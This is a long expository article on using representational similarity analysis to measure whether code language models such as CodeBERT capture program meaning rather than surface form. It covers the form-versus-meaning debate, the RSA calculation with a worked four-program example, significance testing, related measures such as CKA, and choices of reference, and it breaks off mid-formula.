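# Representational similarity analysis as a probe of semantic grounding in code language models

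## Code models, program meaning and two kinds of evaluation

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two sets of representations by comparing the distances within each set. Neuroscientists developed it to relate recordings of brain activity to data from other sources. In *Probing Semantic Grounding in Language Models of Code with Representational Similarity Analysis*, Naik, Patil and colleagues (2022) proposed applying it to neural networks that process source code. They wanted to estimate how far a network's internal vectors reflect what programs mean rather than how they are written, and they tested the method on CodeBERT, a model from 2020. Tools for searching code or detecting bugs use these vectors as input, and vectors that reflect only how programs are written can produce misleading matches.

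### From source text to vectors

A code language model is a neural network trained on source code, often with natural language as well. A tokenizer first cuts the program's text into tokens, which are short pieces such as `return`, a bracket, or part of a variable name. Each token receives a starting vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the Transformer, in which each layer recomputes every token's vector from a weighted mixture of other tokens' vectors. The vector for a variable `x` can therefore carry information about the line where `x` got its value. CodeBERT has twelve such layers, so it produces thirteen sets of vectors for any input, counting the starting vectors.

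An embedding is the vector that a model computes for a piece of code or text at one of these layers. Comparing whole programs requires one vector per program. *CodeBERT* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) puts a special marker in front of every input and uses the marker's final vector as a summary of the sequence. Averaging the token vectors is a common alternative. The choice of layer also matters, because the same program has different embeddings at layer 3 and layer 11.

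CodeBERT is an encoder-only model. Each token's vector draws on the tokens before and after it, and the model outputs vectors rather than text. In a decoder-only model, each token's vector draws only on that token and the ones before it. The model uses the last vector to compute probabilities for the next token, and it generates a program by repeating this step. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024) classes CodeBERT as encoder-only, CodeGen as decoder-only, and CodeT5 and PLBART as encoder-decoder models, which encode an input and then generate from it. Models that generate code also have embeddings in every layer, so researchers can study their vectors in the same way. Code models have grown a great deal. CodeBERT has 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the decoder-only Code World Model, which Meta released in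 September 2025, has 32 billion.

Training usually happens in two stages. The first and longer stage, pre-training, needs no human labels because the correct answers come from the text itself. Feng and colleagues pre-trained CodeBERT on two tasks. In one, they hid 15% of the tokens in a function and its documentation, and the model predicted the hidden tokens. In the other, simple statistical generators swapped in plausible tokens, and the model predicted whether each token was the original. The data came from GitHub and included 2.1 million functions with documentation and 6.4 million without, in six programming languages. The second stage, fine-tuning, continues the training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. For code search, Feng and colleagues gave the model descriptions paired with functions, half of them mismatched, and trained it to recognise the true pairs. Fine-tuning changes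 the model's parameters and therefore its embeddings, so it can change the distance between the embeddings of two unchanged programs.

### What a program looks like and what it does

Neither of CodeBERT's pre-training exercises involves running a program. Both concern form, the sequence of characters on the page, and form is a poor guide to what a program does. These two Python functions have almost no text in common:

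```python
def total(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        s += i
    return s
```

```python
def f(k):
    return k * (k + 1) // 2
```

For every whole number from zero up, both functions return the sum of the numbers up to the input. Given 5, both return 15. Changing one character in the first function, so that `s += i` becomes `s -= i`, makes it return −15 instead. Replacing `range(1, n + 1)` with `range(0, n + 1)` in the original function also changes one character, but the result stays the same because the extra step only adds zero. A model whose embeddings reflected only form would place `total` close to both altered versions and far from `f`.

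Programming languages, unlike English, have exact definitions of meaning. The simplest treats a program as a function from inputs to outputs, so `total` and `f` mean the same thing on every input where they return the same output. A finer definition uses the trace, the sequence of states a program passes through as it runs. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) defines a program's meaning as the collection of all its traces. Under this definition the two functions differ, because `total` passes through a series of partial sums and `f` does not. Formal rules generate the traces. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small-step semantics, in which each rule performs one elementary computation. When `x = 2 + 3` runs, for example, one rule reduces the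 sum to 5 and another stores 5 under the name `x`.

### Whether text alone can teach meaning

The best-known argument that models like CodeBERT cannot learn program meaning comes from Bender and Koller (2020). *Climbing towards NLU* defines meaning as a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, usually the speaker's communicative intent. Understanding then means recovering that intent from the form. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn this relation, however much text it is given, because its data contains only the form.

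Bender and Koller illustrate the point with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers. The octopus is good at finding statistical patterns, and after listening for a long time it can imitate one of the speakers in small talk. When the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, a stock compliment may still pass as a sensible reply, even though the octopus has never connected the words "rope" and "coconut" with anything. It fails when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, because a useful answer requires knowing which things in the world the words refer to. In a second thought experiment, a language model is trained on all the well-formed Java on GitHub, without a compiler or sample inputs and outputs, and then asked to execute a program. Bender and Koller grant that this test is unfair,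 but argue that it is unfair because the training data contain no information on how to run the code.

Real code does contain such information, because repositories include unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether a function gives the expected result. A line such as `assert total(5) == 15` gives an input and its expected output in plain text, and it is usually true because programmers write assertions that they expect to pass. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could in principle learn the meaning of Java this way. They add that a human developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret unit tests, which would give it partial grounding in addition to form.

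How much could assertions teach? Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned the dispute into mathematics. They gave an idealised learner more help than any collection of code could offer: an oracle that answers, for any two expressions and any surrounding code, whether the two have the same value there. The learner must convert each expression e into a representation μ(e). A separate procedure δ, without access to the oracle, then has to judge from the representations whether two expressions are equal in a context κ:

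> value of e in κ = value of e′ in κ, if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′), κ) = true

Here μ(e) is the representation a language model computes, so the condition is close to what one would require of an ideal embedding.

If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as `2+6` does in plain arithmetic, the learner can succeed. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, stops at the first one the oracle marks as equal to e, and returns that string's position in the list. `2+6` and `8` therefore get the same number, so δ only has to compare numbers.

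The scheme fails for variables, because `x` can be 3 in one place and 7 in another. Merrill and colleagues showed that this difficulty can be insurmountable by constructing a family of Python-based languages that differ only in the value of a constant M, which may be any natural number or infinity. Each program defines a function `leq()` that returns `n < M`, with a specific number in place of n, and then prints either `leq()` or `True`. If M is infinite, the two expressions are equal in every program. But a learner can make only finitely many queries before it fixes its representations. Suppose the largest n it queried was 1,000. It would have received the same answers if M had been 1,001, so it ends with the same representations for both languages. At n = 5,000, however, `leq()` is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001, so δ must be wrong about one of the two languages.

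This impossibility result is real but narrow. The learner fails because it does not know the constant M, and with M it could evaluate every program in the language. If n has an upper limit, a binary search finds M quickly. The definition also allows no errors, but an embedding can be useful if it is right most of the time. For CodeBERT, it may matter more that the dataset Feng and colleagues used excludes functions with "test" in their names, which must have removed many of the unit tests that the hopeful reply depends on.

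Jin and Rinard answered Bender and Koller with an experiment. They trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language in which commands move a robot around a grid. Each program followed a specification made up of five input grids and their matching output grids, and the model was trained only to predict the next token. After training, it wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new specifications. The training text never showed the grid partway through a program, yet a small classifier could read the robot's position and direction, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it, from the model's internal vectors with 79.1% accuracy. To check whether the classifier was working out these states itself from commands stored in the vectors, Jin and Rinard reassigned the commands' meanings and trained a new classifier on the same vectors. Accuracy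 fell to 66.7%. With a larger classifier the fall was smaller, from 82.3% to 76.1%, so the classifier probably did some of the interpreting.

The experiment shows that next-token prediction can produce some representation of what a program does, without a built-in mechanism for reading tests. It does not show that form alone suffices in Bender and Koller's sense, because every training example included inputs and outputs. The programs were also just sequences of commands, with no loops or conditionals.

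Developers have since added execution data to training instead of relying on what the text happens to contain. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) trained the Code World Model on traces of more than 120 million Python functions that show each executed line with the values of the local variables before and after it. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes it as the first model with public weights trained this way at large scale. Bender and Koller's Java argument does not apply to such a model, because the argument assumes training data that lacks what the code does when it runs, and these traces supply it.

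It is still unclear whether models apply the rules of a language or reproduce habits. Thimmaiah and colleagues gave eleven leading models a small C-like language together with its formal rules. Under the usual rules, the best model predicted a program's final state with about 90% accuracy. Accuracy dropped by as much as 40 to 60 points when the rules swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that `+` subtracted, or when programs grew more complex. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) reports a similar drop for open coding models that had to predict whether a program would halt on an error. A model could fail in this way and still have a good grasp of what `+` normally does. The failures indicate that written instructions do not easily override that grasp.

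### A narrower sense of grounding

In philosophy, grounding usually means the connection between symbols and the things they are about. Bender and Koller cite the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who pointed out that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, since each definition leads only to more Chinese. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the worry that, without grounding, a system's representations have meaning only for an outside interpreter. Philosophers have not settled whether language models can overcome this problem. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) wrote that they knew of no definitive reason to think the models could not, and that scepticism might be premature.

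The RSA work on code uses a more modest sense of semantic grounding, the degree to which a model's embeddings reflect what programs mean and not only how they are written. A model could do well by this standard if it placed a function that adds sales tax to a price near every other function that does the same calculation, even without any link between the variable `price` and money. Bender and Koller accept that neural representations capture similarity of meaning, but call that similarity a weak reflection of meaning itself. RSA measures this similarity, which may be all that someone searching a code base needs.

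### Testing the output or examining the vectors

There are two broad ways to find out what a code model has learned. Extrinsic evaluation measures performance on a task, and the standard example is to have the model write a program from a description and run it against tests. Intrinsic evaluation examines the model's internal representations. Naik and colleagues regard testing generated code as complete from the standpoint of program semantics, but give three reasons for also wanting an intrinsic measure.

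They first argue that a passing test shows only that the model generated the right tokens, which does not guarantee that it has grasped what those tokens mean. They cite Bender and Koller, but the citation supports this argument less well than it seems to. Bender and Koller's criterion for knowing a programming language is behavioural, the ability to execute its code, and they predict that a system trained on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. A safer argument is that output and embeddings are separate objects, so success in one does not establish the quality of the other.

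Naik and colleagues also observe that many applications never generate code. A search tool can compute the embeddings of a million functions in advance, embed the user's query when it arrives, and return the functions with the nearest vectors, so its results depend entirely on the embeddings. Feng and colleagues tested this kind of search on Ruby using mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the position of the right answer in the results, so a perfect score is 1. After fine-tuning, CodeBERT scored 0.687 and a comparison model pre-trained on code without text scored 0.165. A search score is itself an extrinsic measure, and a developer who cares only about search may need no other. An intrinsic measure becomes useful when the same embeddings have to serve several purposes, or when the developer wants to know why a search tool fails.

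The remaining reason, a technical one, is that encoder-only models cannot generate code to run. Researchers can attach a decoder, as Feng and colleagues did to make CodeBERT write documentation, but the decoder needs its own training, and the output then reflects both the encoder and the decoder. This limitation mattered more for CodeBERT than it does for a model such as CWM, which researchers can test with either kind of evaluation.

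Feng and colleagues hid the word `max` or `min` in a function and had CodeBERT choose between the two without any fine-tuning. It chose correctly in 85.7% of cases, against 62.5% for RoBERTa, a similar model trained on ordinary text. CodeBERT's accuracy fell to 59.1% when it was given only the documentation and the preceding code. This kind of test covers one word at a time. Trained probes, such as the classifiers in the Karel experiment, can cover more, but they require a labelled property to predict and leave some doubt about how much the classifier contributed. RSA avoids the classifier by comparing the distances between the model's representations of whole programs with the distances between those programs in an independent reference for their meaning.

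## How two sets of vectors become one score

Naik and colleagues embedded natural-language descriptions of the programs with BERT, a language model trained on ordinary text, and used the distances between those embeddings as their reference. The calculation is the same for other references.

### From vectors to distances to a score

Suppose there are N programs, each with a description. The code model computes a vector cᵢ for program i, and the text model computes a vector sᵢ for its description. The researcher then calculates how dissimilar every two programs are and, separately, how dissimilar every two descriptions are:

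> Dᵢⱼ = 1 − ρ(cᵢ, cⱼ)
>
> Rᵢⱼ = 1 − ρ(sᵢ, sⱼ)

D is the model's dissimilarity matrix and R is the reference matrix. Each has N rows and N columns. The diagonal contains only zeros, because every item is at distance zero from itself, and the entries below the diagonal repeat the ones above it. The researcher therefore keeps only the N(N − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal, writes them out in the same order for both matrices, and correlates the two lists d and r:

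> RSA score = ρ(d, r)

The calculation measures the distances between the programs' vectors and the distances between the descriptions' vectors, then compares the two lists of distances. It never compares a program's vector with a description's vector.

The symbol ρ stands for Spearman correlation, which Naik and colleagues use at both stages. To correlate two lists, one replaces each value with its rank in its own list, gives tied values the average of the ranks they occupy, and computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks. If aₖ and bₖ are the ranks of the k-th values, and ā and b̄ are the mean ranks, then

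> ρ = Σ(aₖ − ā)(bₖ − b̄) / √[ Σ(aₖ − ā)² · Σ(bₖ − b̄)² ]

The rank correlation at each stage lies between −1 and 1. The first stage ranks the coordinates of each vector, and a CodeBERT embedding has 768 of them. Two programs count as close if the coordinates that rank high for one also rank high for the other. The second stage ranks the distances between programs and between their descriptions. A high score means that pairs of programs that are far apart in the model mostly have descriptions that are far apart too.

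The reasons for using ranks differ between the two stages. *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) used Spearman distance between vectors because earlier work had found that a few oversized coordinates that have little influence on a model's behaviour can distort other measures. However, Euclidean and cosine distance gave nearly identical results in that study. For comparing matrices, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends ranks because there is usually no reason to expect the distances in one space to be proportional to those in another.

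### Four programs

Four short programs can serve as an example. Program A sums a list of numbers with a loop, B sums a list recursively (by calling itself on a shorter list), C finds the largest number in a list with a loop, and D reverses a string. The four programs form six pairs. In the reference, A and B are at distance 0 because they do the same thing. C is fairly close to both because it also reduces a list to one number. D is far from the other three.

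A form-driven model places A and C close together because both loop over a list, and it separates the two sums, whereas a meaning-driven model places the two sums together. The distances below are invented for illustration, with their ranks in brackets.

| Pair | Reference | Form-driven model | Meaning-driven model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0 (1) | 0.5 (3) | 0.1 (1) |
| AC | 0.4 (2.5) | 0.1 (1) | 0.3 (2) |
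| AD | 0.9 (5.5) | 0.6 (5) | 0.8 (6) |
| BC | 0.4 (2.5) | 0.55 (4) | 0.4 (3) |
| BD | 0.9 (5.5) | 0.3 (2) | 0.7 (5) |
| CD | 0.8 (4) | 0.7 (6) | 0.6 (4) |

The mean rank in every column is 3.5. For the form-driven model, the products of the deviations from that mean add up to 4.5. Dividing by √(16.5 × 17.5), which is about 17, gives a score of 0.26. For the meaning-driven model, the products add up to 16.5, and the score is 0.97.

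A model whose six distances all differ can score at most 0.97 here, because the reference contains two ties, AC with BC and AD with BD, and separating tied pairs even slightly keeps the score below 1. Ties become a bigger problem when researchers compare a graded reference with a coarse candidate, such as "same task" against "different task". In a simulation by Nili and colleagues, Spearman correlation ranked two such candidates significantly above the matrix that had generated the data. They recommend Kendall's τ_A instead. For every two entries in the list, it checks whether both matrices put them in the same order. It then subtracts the number of opposite orders from the number of matching ones and divides by the total number of comparisons. A tie adds nothing to either count, so leaving pairs tied does not raise a candidate's score. On this measure the form-driven model scores 0.20 and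 the meaning-driven model 0.87.

The score depends only on the order of the distances, so it would not change if every distance in the meaning-driven column were a hundred times smaller. Two models can therefore get the same score even if one separates unrelated programs widely and the other barely separates them. Anyone building an application that needs a clear margin between good and bad matches would have to measure that margin separately.

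### Comparing spaces without training

The vectors for programs and descriptions come from different networks, so coordinate 12 of a program's vector does not correspond to coordinate 12 of a description's vector, and the two vectors may have different numbers of coordinates. One remedy is to train a mapping from one space to the other. But a linear map between two 768-dimensional spaces has almost 590,000 adjustable weights, so with only a few hundred programs it could usually fit the training items perfectly even if the spaces were unrelated. The researcher would then need more programs to test whether the mapping reflected a real relationship between the spaces.

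RSA avoids the problem because both matrices have one row per program, however long the underlying vectors are. Similarly, a table of distances between cities can be checked against a map of any orientation or scale. If the distances are straight-line (Euclidean), rotating, reflecting or shifting all the vectors together leaves them unchanged. Stretching the vectors uniformly multiplies every distance by the same number, which doesn't affect the correlation between the two lists of distances.

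*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such methods, points out that these properties depend on the measure used at the first stage. Rotating all the vectors together does not change the cosine distance between them, but shifting them can. Rotation can change the Spearman distance used in the CodeBERT study, because it mixes the coordinates and can change their ranks. Spearman distance stays the same if all vectors have their coordinates reordered in the same way, or if a vector's values are transformed without changing their order.

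Because RSA has no training step, every coordinate affects the score, whether or not it relates to meaning. If a model stored what a program computes in 20 coordinates and the program's layout in the other 748, the layout would largely determine the distances and the score would be low, although a trained probe could recover the meaning from the 20. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) describes versions of RSA that fit a weight to each feature. These versions are less simple because, like any fitted model, they need held-out items for testing.

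### Where the method came from

*Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models* (Kriegeskorte, 2009) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman. They proposed that things that resemble each other in the world should have internal representations that resemble each other, but that a mental image of a square need not be square in any sense. They called this match between the two patterns of resemblance a second-order isomorphism.

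Paul Churchland suggested that a concept's meaning is its position in a neural network's activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that one could then never say whether two networks shared a concept, because their spaces have different dimensions. In *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied that networks with different dimensions can still be compared by the distances between their activation vectors. They computed the Euclidean distance between every pair of activation vectors in each network and correlated the two lists, which is the core of RSA.

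They tested the measure on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into five categories, using four encodings of the samples and five networks for each encoding. Networks that shared an encoding but started from different random weights had internal distances that correlated above 0.87. The correlations were still above 0.8 between networks that used different encodings, for three of the four encodings, even though the binary inputs correlated at only about 0.6 with the inputs in the other two. A longer version appeared in 2000.

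Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini brought the approach to brain research in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). Researchers did not know which unit of a computational model corresponded to which channel of a brain scanner, but they could compare distance matrices without knowing this. Most of the statistical methods for RSA come from brain research, where samples were small and measurements noisy, so researchers had to consider carefully whether their results were due to chance.

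### When a score could be chance

For the meaning-driven model, the standard test gives the correlation of 0.97 across six distances a p-value of about 0.001. The test treats the six distances as independent observations. If they were, unrelated lists would produce a correlation this strong about one time in a thousand.

The test does not apply here, because the distances share programs. Program A is in three of the six pairs, so if the model gave A an unusual vector for some irrelevant reason, all three distances would change. With 100 programs there are 4,950 distances, but each program affects 99 of them.

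A permutation test accounts for this by shuffling programs rather than distances. The researcher reassigns the program labels in one matrix, moving rows and columns together, and recomputes the score. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffled scores at least as high as the original. Each shuffle keeps the internal structure of both matrices and breaks only the link between them.

Four programs can be labelled in 24 ways, including the original. A and B are interchangeable in the reference, so swapping them does not change the score, and every score occurs at least twice. The p-value therefore cannot fall below 2/24, or 0.083. The meaning-driven model's result, which the naive test counted as strong evidence, reaches this minimum, but the experiment is too small for any result to meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

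For the form-driven model, 8 of the 24 labellings give a score of 0.26 or more, so its p-value is 0.33. Its highest score, 0.79, comes from swapping the labels B and C, which treats the two loop programs as the two sums. Nili and colleagues say a permutation test needs at least seven items, since six have only 720 orderings. Their software requires at least 20 items.

Permutation tests cannot show that one model is better than another, because shuffling simulates matrices that are unrelated, not two models that are equally related to the reference. Nili and colleagues and Schütt and colleagues compare models with the bootstrap instead. The researcher draws many new sets of programs from the original set, with repeats allowed, and scores both models on each one. The spread of a model's scores estimates how much they would vary with other programs of the same kind. To compare the models, the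 researcher looks at the difference between their scores on each set.

When a draw repeats a program, the distance between the two copies is zero in both matrices. Including that pair would artificially raise every model's score, so Schütt and colleagues leave such pairs out. If the draw is A, A, C, D, five distances remain without the pair AA, and the form-driven model scores 0.67. If the draw is B, B, C, D, it scores −0.67. With only four programs, the model's score of 0.26 is therefore almost no guide to how it would do on others.

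Large samples create the opposite problem. Fang (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision*, trained a small network to predict what an agent would see as it moved at random through a grid. Fang then compared distances between the network's internal vectors with differences in the agent's position and direction. The 500 sampled states formed 124,750 pairs. With that many pairs, a correlation of 0.035 had a p-value below 10⁻³⁰, but an untrained network with random weights scored 0.029. Fang warns against reading such significance as a large effect.

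The same caution applies to the CodeBERT results. Naik and colleagues report p-values below 0.05 for all their scores but describe no permutation test or bootstrap. If each of their 255 test problems contributed one program, there were 32,385 pairs, and the standard formula would make a correlation of about 0.011 significant at that level. They also computed scores for 13 layers in six languages, which makes 78 tests before any fine-tuning. Even with a valid test, about four of these would be significant by chance. Nili and colleagues correct for such repeated testing in their software. The CodeBERT scores may still reflect real correlations, but the reported p-values add little evidence beyond the scores themselves.

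### How high is high?

Even a statistically significant score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Schütt and colleagues observe that the matrices of very different systems tend to correlate positively, because physically similar items are close in almost any representation. Two programs that share most of their tokens will have similar vectors even in a network with random weights, and their descriptions will often share words too. Schütt and colleagues use the term "single-model-significance fallacy" for treating a significant score as support for a particular model.

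An untrained copy of the model is a more useful baseline than zero. It has the same architecture and reads the same tokens, so the difference between its score and the trained model's score shows what training added. In Fang's experiment, the trained network's score for position averaged 0.144, about five times the untrained network's. For direction, the final score of 0.035 was barely above the untrained network's, and the significance test did not distinguish these two results. Naik and colleagues compared CodeBERT before and after fine-tuning but did not score a copy with random weights, so their scores for the pre-trained model don't show how much came from pre-training and how much from the architecture and tokens.

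A researcher could also replace the model's matrix with one that records, for each pair of programs, the share of tokens they do not have in common. If this matrix matched the reference as well as the model's did, the model's score would not be evidence that its embeddings capture anything beyond form.

One can also replace the reference. Papadimitriou and Prince compared vocabulary vectors with a classification of English verbs, in which verbs of the same class were at distance 0. As a control, they filled the same number of classes, of the same sizes, with random words. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, compared the internal vectors of eight language models with word similarities derived from the models' own answers in association tasks. They also compared the same vectors with similarities from older word-embedding models, which showed how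 much of the match a generic account of word meaning would produce.

Even a perfect model may score below 1 because the reference is noisy. The noise ceiling is the highest score one could expect given that noise, and neuroscientists estimate it from differences between people. Suppose ten people each supply a dissimilarity matrix. Nili and colleagues convert the matrices to ranks, average them, and correlate the average with each person's matrix. The mean of these correlations is an upper bound because the average includes each person's own matrix. For a lower bound, they correlate each person's matrix with the average of the other nine. A model that scores between the bounds fits as well as can be measured with these data. If both bounds are low, the data need improving rather than the model.

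A trained code model has no measurement noise of this kind, because it gives the same program the same embedding every time. The noise comes from the reference, since two people would describe a program differently and two text models would place the same descriptions at different distances. A researcher with several sets of descriptions, or several text models, could estimate a ceiling in the way just described. Naik and colleagues had one description per problem and one text model, so a score of 0.4, for example, could mean either that CodeBERT represents meaning poorly or that noise in the reference keeps any model from scoring much higher.

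For these reasons, RSA scores are safest to use for comparing one layer with another, or a model before and after fine-tuning, on the same programs and with the same reference. Papadimitriou and Prince interpret their scores this way. They did not expect high scores against a reference as simple as part of speech, because a high score would mean that the vectors encoded little else.

### Two related measures

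Much of the work on neural networks uses centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead, which *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, lists among the most common. CKA also compares two item-by-item matrices, but it fills them with dot products between vectors and not with distances. Let X and Y hold the two sets of vectors, one row per item, with the mean of every column subtracted. The linear version is

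> CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This equals the cosine of the angle between the matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which contain the dot products. As *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes, a centred form of RSA is equivalent to CKA. The reason is that subtracting the row and column means from a matrix of squared Euclidean distances leaves the centred dot products multiplied by −2, and the constant cancels. The version of RSA in the CodeBERT study differs from CKA because it uses ranks. CKA uses the actual sizes, so the directions in which the vectors vary most have more influence on it. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) applied both methods to brain recordings of people viewing scenes. The results correlated at 0.91 across brain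 regions, though CKA gave some regions higher values and others lower ones. Switching RSA from Pearson to Spearman correlation changed much less, with a correlation of 0.99.

A more direct approach would be to measure how similar each program's vector is to the vector of its own description and average over all programs. This matched-pair average and the RSA score can differ widely. For example, three descriptions might have vectors in a plane at angles of 0, 10 and 90 degrees, and their matching programs at 90, 100 and 180 degrees. The angles between vectors are the same in both sets, so the RSA score is 1. But every program is at a right angle to its own description, so the average cosine similarity is 0. If the descriptions are instead at 0, 4 and 20 degrees and the programs at 0, 14 and 10, each program is within 10 degrees of its description, and the average cosine similarity is 0.99.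 But the two closest descriptions belong to the two programs that are furthest apart, and the RSA score is −0.5.

The matched-pair average makes sense only if one model, or two models trained together, maps code and text into a shared space. It would be close to meaningless with CodeBERT for the programs and a separately trained BERT for the descriptions. Searching code with a text query also requires a shared space, which a high RSA score does not guarantee. Searching for programs similar to a given program doesn't involve comparing code with text, so it depends on the distances among programs, which RSA uses.

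## What is taken as the ground truth for meaning

An RSA score measures how well a model's distances agree with a chosen reference, so the reference determines what counts as "meaning" in a study. In *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, Chrupała and Alishahi (2019) showed how much the score depends on that choice. They used arithmetic expressions such as ((6+2)−(3+7)), calculated modulo 10, because each has an exact meaning, which is its value (8 in this case). They trained one small network to predict the value and another to predict how many levels of nesting the expression had. The value network scored 0.62 against a reference matrix of differences in value, but only 0.05 against one of differences in depth. The depth network scored 0.01 and 0.72 respectively. A trained probe could read the value from the value network almost perfectly, so a researcher using only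 the depth reference would have badly underrated that network.

Even two references from the same source can disagree. Schiekiera and colleagues compared language models' internal vectors with the models' own word associations. They found a much closer match when the models had to pick related words from a fixed list than when they could name any words. With free answers, two cue words seldom drew overlapping responses, so the resulting matrix held less information about how similar the cue words were.

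### Task descriptions

For their reference, Naik and colleagues counted two programs as the same if they shared a description, and as nearly the same if BERT gave their descriptions similar vectors. This reference is convenient because it gives a graded distance between any two programs, in any programming languages, without anyone having to run them.

The distances are only as reliable as the text model, though, and BERT was not trained to judge whether two tasks need the same computation. The descriptions in the CodeBERT study come from programming problems, which often present the task through a story. One problem might ask for the fastest train route between two cities and another for the number of carriages a train needs. Their descriptions share a topic and many words, but the programs have little in common.

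*Beyond the Surface* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three problems. In the first, a shopper wants the most expensive gift within a budget, from a list sorted by price. In the second, a shopper wants the set of gifts with the highest total price within a budget. In the third, a spaceship's reactor needs the strongest crystal below a safety threshold, from a list sorted by strength. The first and third problems call for the same program, a binary search, which repeatedly halves the list. The second calls for a method of choosing among combinations. A reference based on wording would place the two shopping problems close together and the spaceship problem far from both.

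To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues had a language model reword programming problems without changing their logic, then tested whether search methods could find the reworded versions. A word-matching method had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.186, and a text embedding model called DPR had 0.057. After training on such rewordings, DPR reached 0.755. The test used the same kind of rewordings as the training, which inflates the last figure, but the result still suggests that a better text model could fix part of the problem.

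Li and Mooney's *AlgoSimBench* deliberately sets wording against algorithm in 402 multiple-choice questions. Each asks which of four problems needs the same algorithm as a given one. The right answer has dissimilar wording, and the three wrong answers have similar wording but need other algorithms. BART, a text model, was correct 13.2% of the time when it compared problem statements, well below the 25% expected from guessing, partly because Li and Mooney picked the wrong answers for their textual similarity. When the models compared the solutions' code instead, BART's accuracy rose to 33.3% and CodeBERT's rose from 7.0% to 36.3%. The code evidently carried information about the algorithm that the embedded statements did not. A code model that groups programs by algorithm could therefore score lower on RSA if it is compared with a text model that groups their descriptions by story.

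Naik and colleagues removed one source of error by translating the non-English descriptions into English and checking the translations by hand. A more basic limitation would remain even with a perfect text model, because every program submitted for a problem gets the same description of the requested task, whether or not the program works.

### Problem identity and algorithm tags

A researcher can avoid the text model by using only problem labels. Programs that solve the same problem are at distance 0, and all other pairs are at distance 1. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of label when it subtracts the average similarity of mismatched programs in different languages from the average similarity of programs for the same problem. In *Lost in the Latent Space*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 3,712 contest problems, each with a solution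 in C++, Java and Python, and checked whether a program's ten nearest neighbours in the other languages included a solution to the same problem. The success rate ranged from 12.6% for UniXcoder, a code model from 2022, to 99.6% for CodeR, from 2025.

If the programs have passed the problem's tests, a shared label is good evidence that they do the same thing. But the labels don't show how similar two different problems are. A program that adds up a list is as far from one that averages it as from one that plays chess. The reference also needs several programs per problem. With one program for each, every distance in the reference matrix is 1, all the ranks are tied, and the correlation formula divides zero by zero.

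Labels can also separate programs that belong together. The contest site Codeforces uses some problems in two of its divisions, and Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, removed 966 duplicates from an initial 11,690 problems. *CPRet* (Deng, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that duplicate and highly similar contest problems are becoming more common. Labels would put solutions to two copies of a problem at distance 1, a mistake that the description reference would mostly avoid.

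Problem identity also ignores how a program works. Jangra and Muresan searched for pairs of correct solutions that used different algorithms and selected one pair for each of 7,623 problems. In 3,276 of the pairs, the solutions belonged to different paradigms, such as one that simulated a process step by step and one that encoded it in the bits of a number. The share among ordinary submissions is presumably lower, because they chose the pairs for their differences. A distance of 0 between two such solutions is right if meaning is the function from inputs to outputs, but wrong if meaning includes the execution trace.

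A stricter choice is to treat programs as having the same meaning only if they are versions of one program. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) compares functions with copies with changed names and with equivalents in other programming languages. It calls this RSA, but the calculation is a matched-pair average.

Algorithm tags such as "greedy" or "graphs" allow some degrees of similarity between problems. The distance between two problems could be the share of their combined tags that they do not have in common, so a problem tagged "greedy" and "sorting" would be at distance 0.67 from one tagged "greedy" and "graphs". Li and Mooney consider the tags on contest sites too general, since a tag like "dynamic programming" covers many different techniques, and they collected 231 finer labels instead. Sun and colleagues likewise caution that tags do not fully characterise what a program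 does. Tags usually describe the problem's expected solution, so a slow brute-force program would carry the tag of a faster method it does not use.

### Trees and graphs

Naik and colleagues suggest that stricter references could come from the structure of the code. A syntax tree records how the parts of a program nest. A control-flow graph shows which statements can run after which, and a data-flow graph links each use of a variable to the places its value came from. Software can derive all three from the code without a neural network.

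To turn trees into distances, Chrupała and Alishahi used a tree kernel, which counts the fragments that two trees share. A fragment is a connected piece of the tree that includes either all of a node's children or none of them. If K(T₁, T₂) is the number of shared fragments, the normalised kernel is

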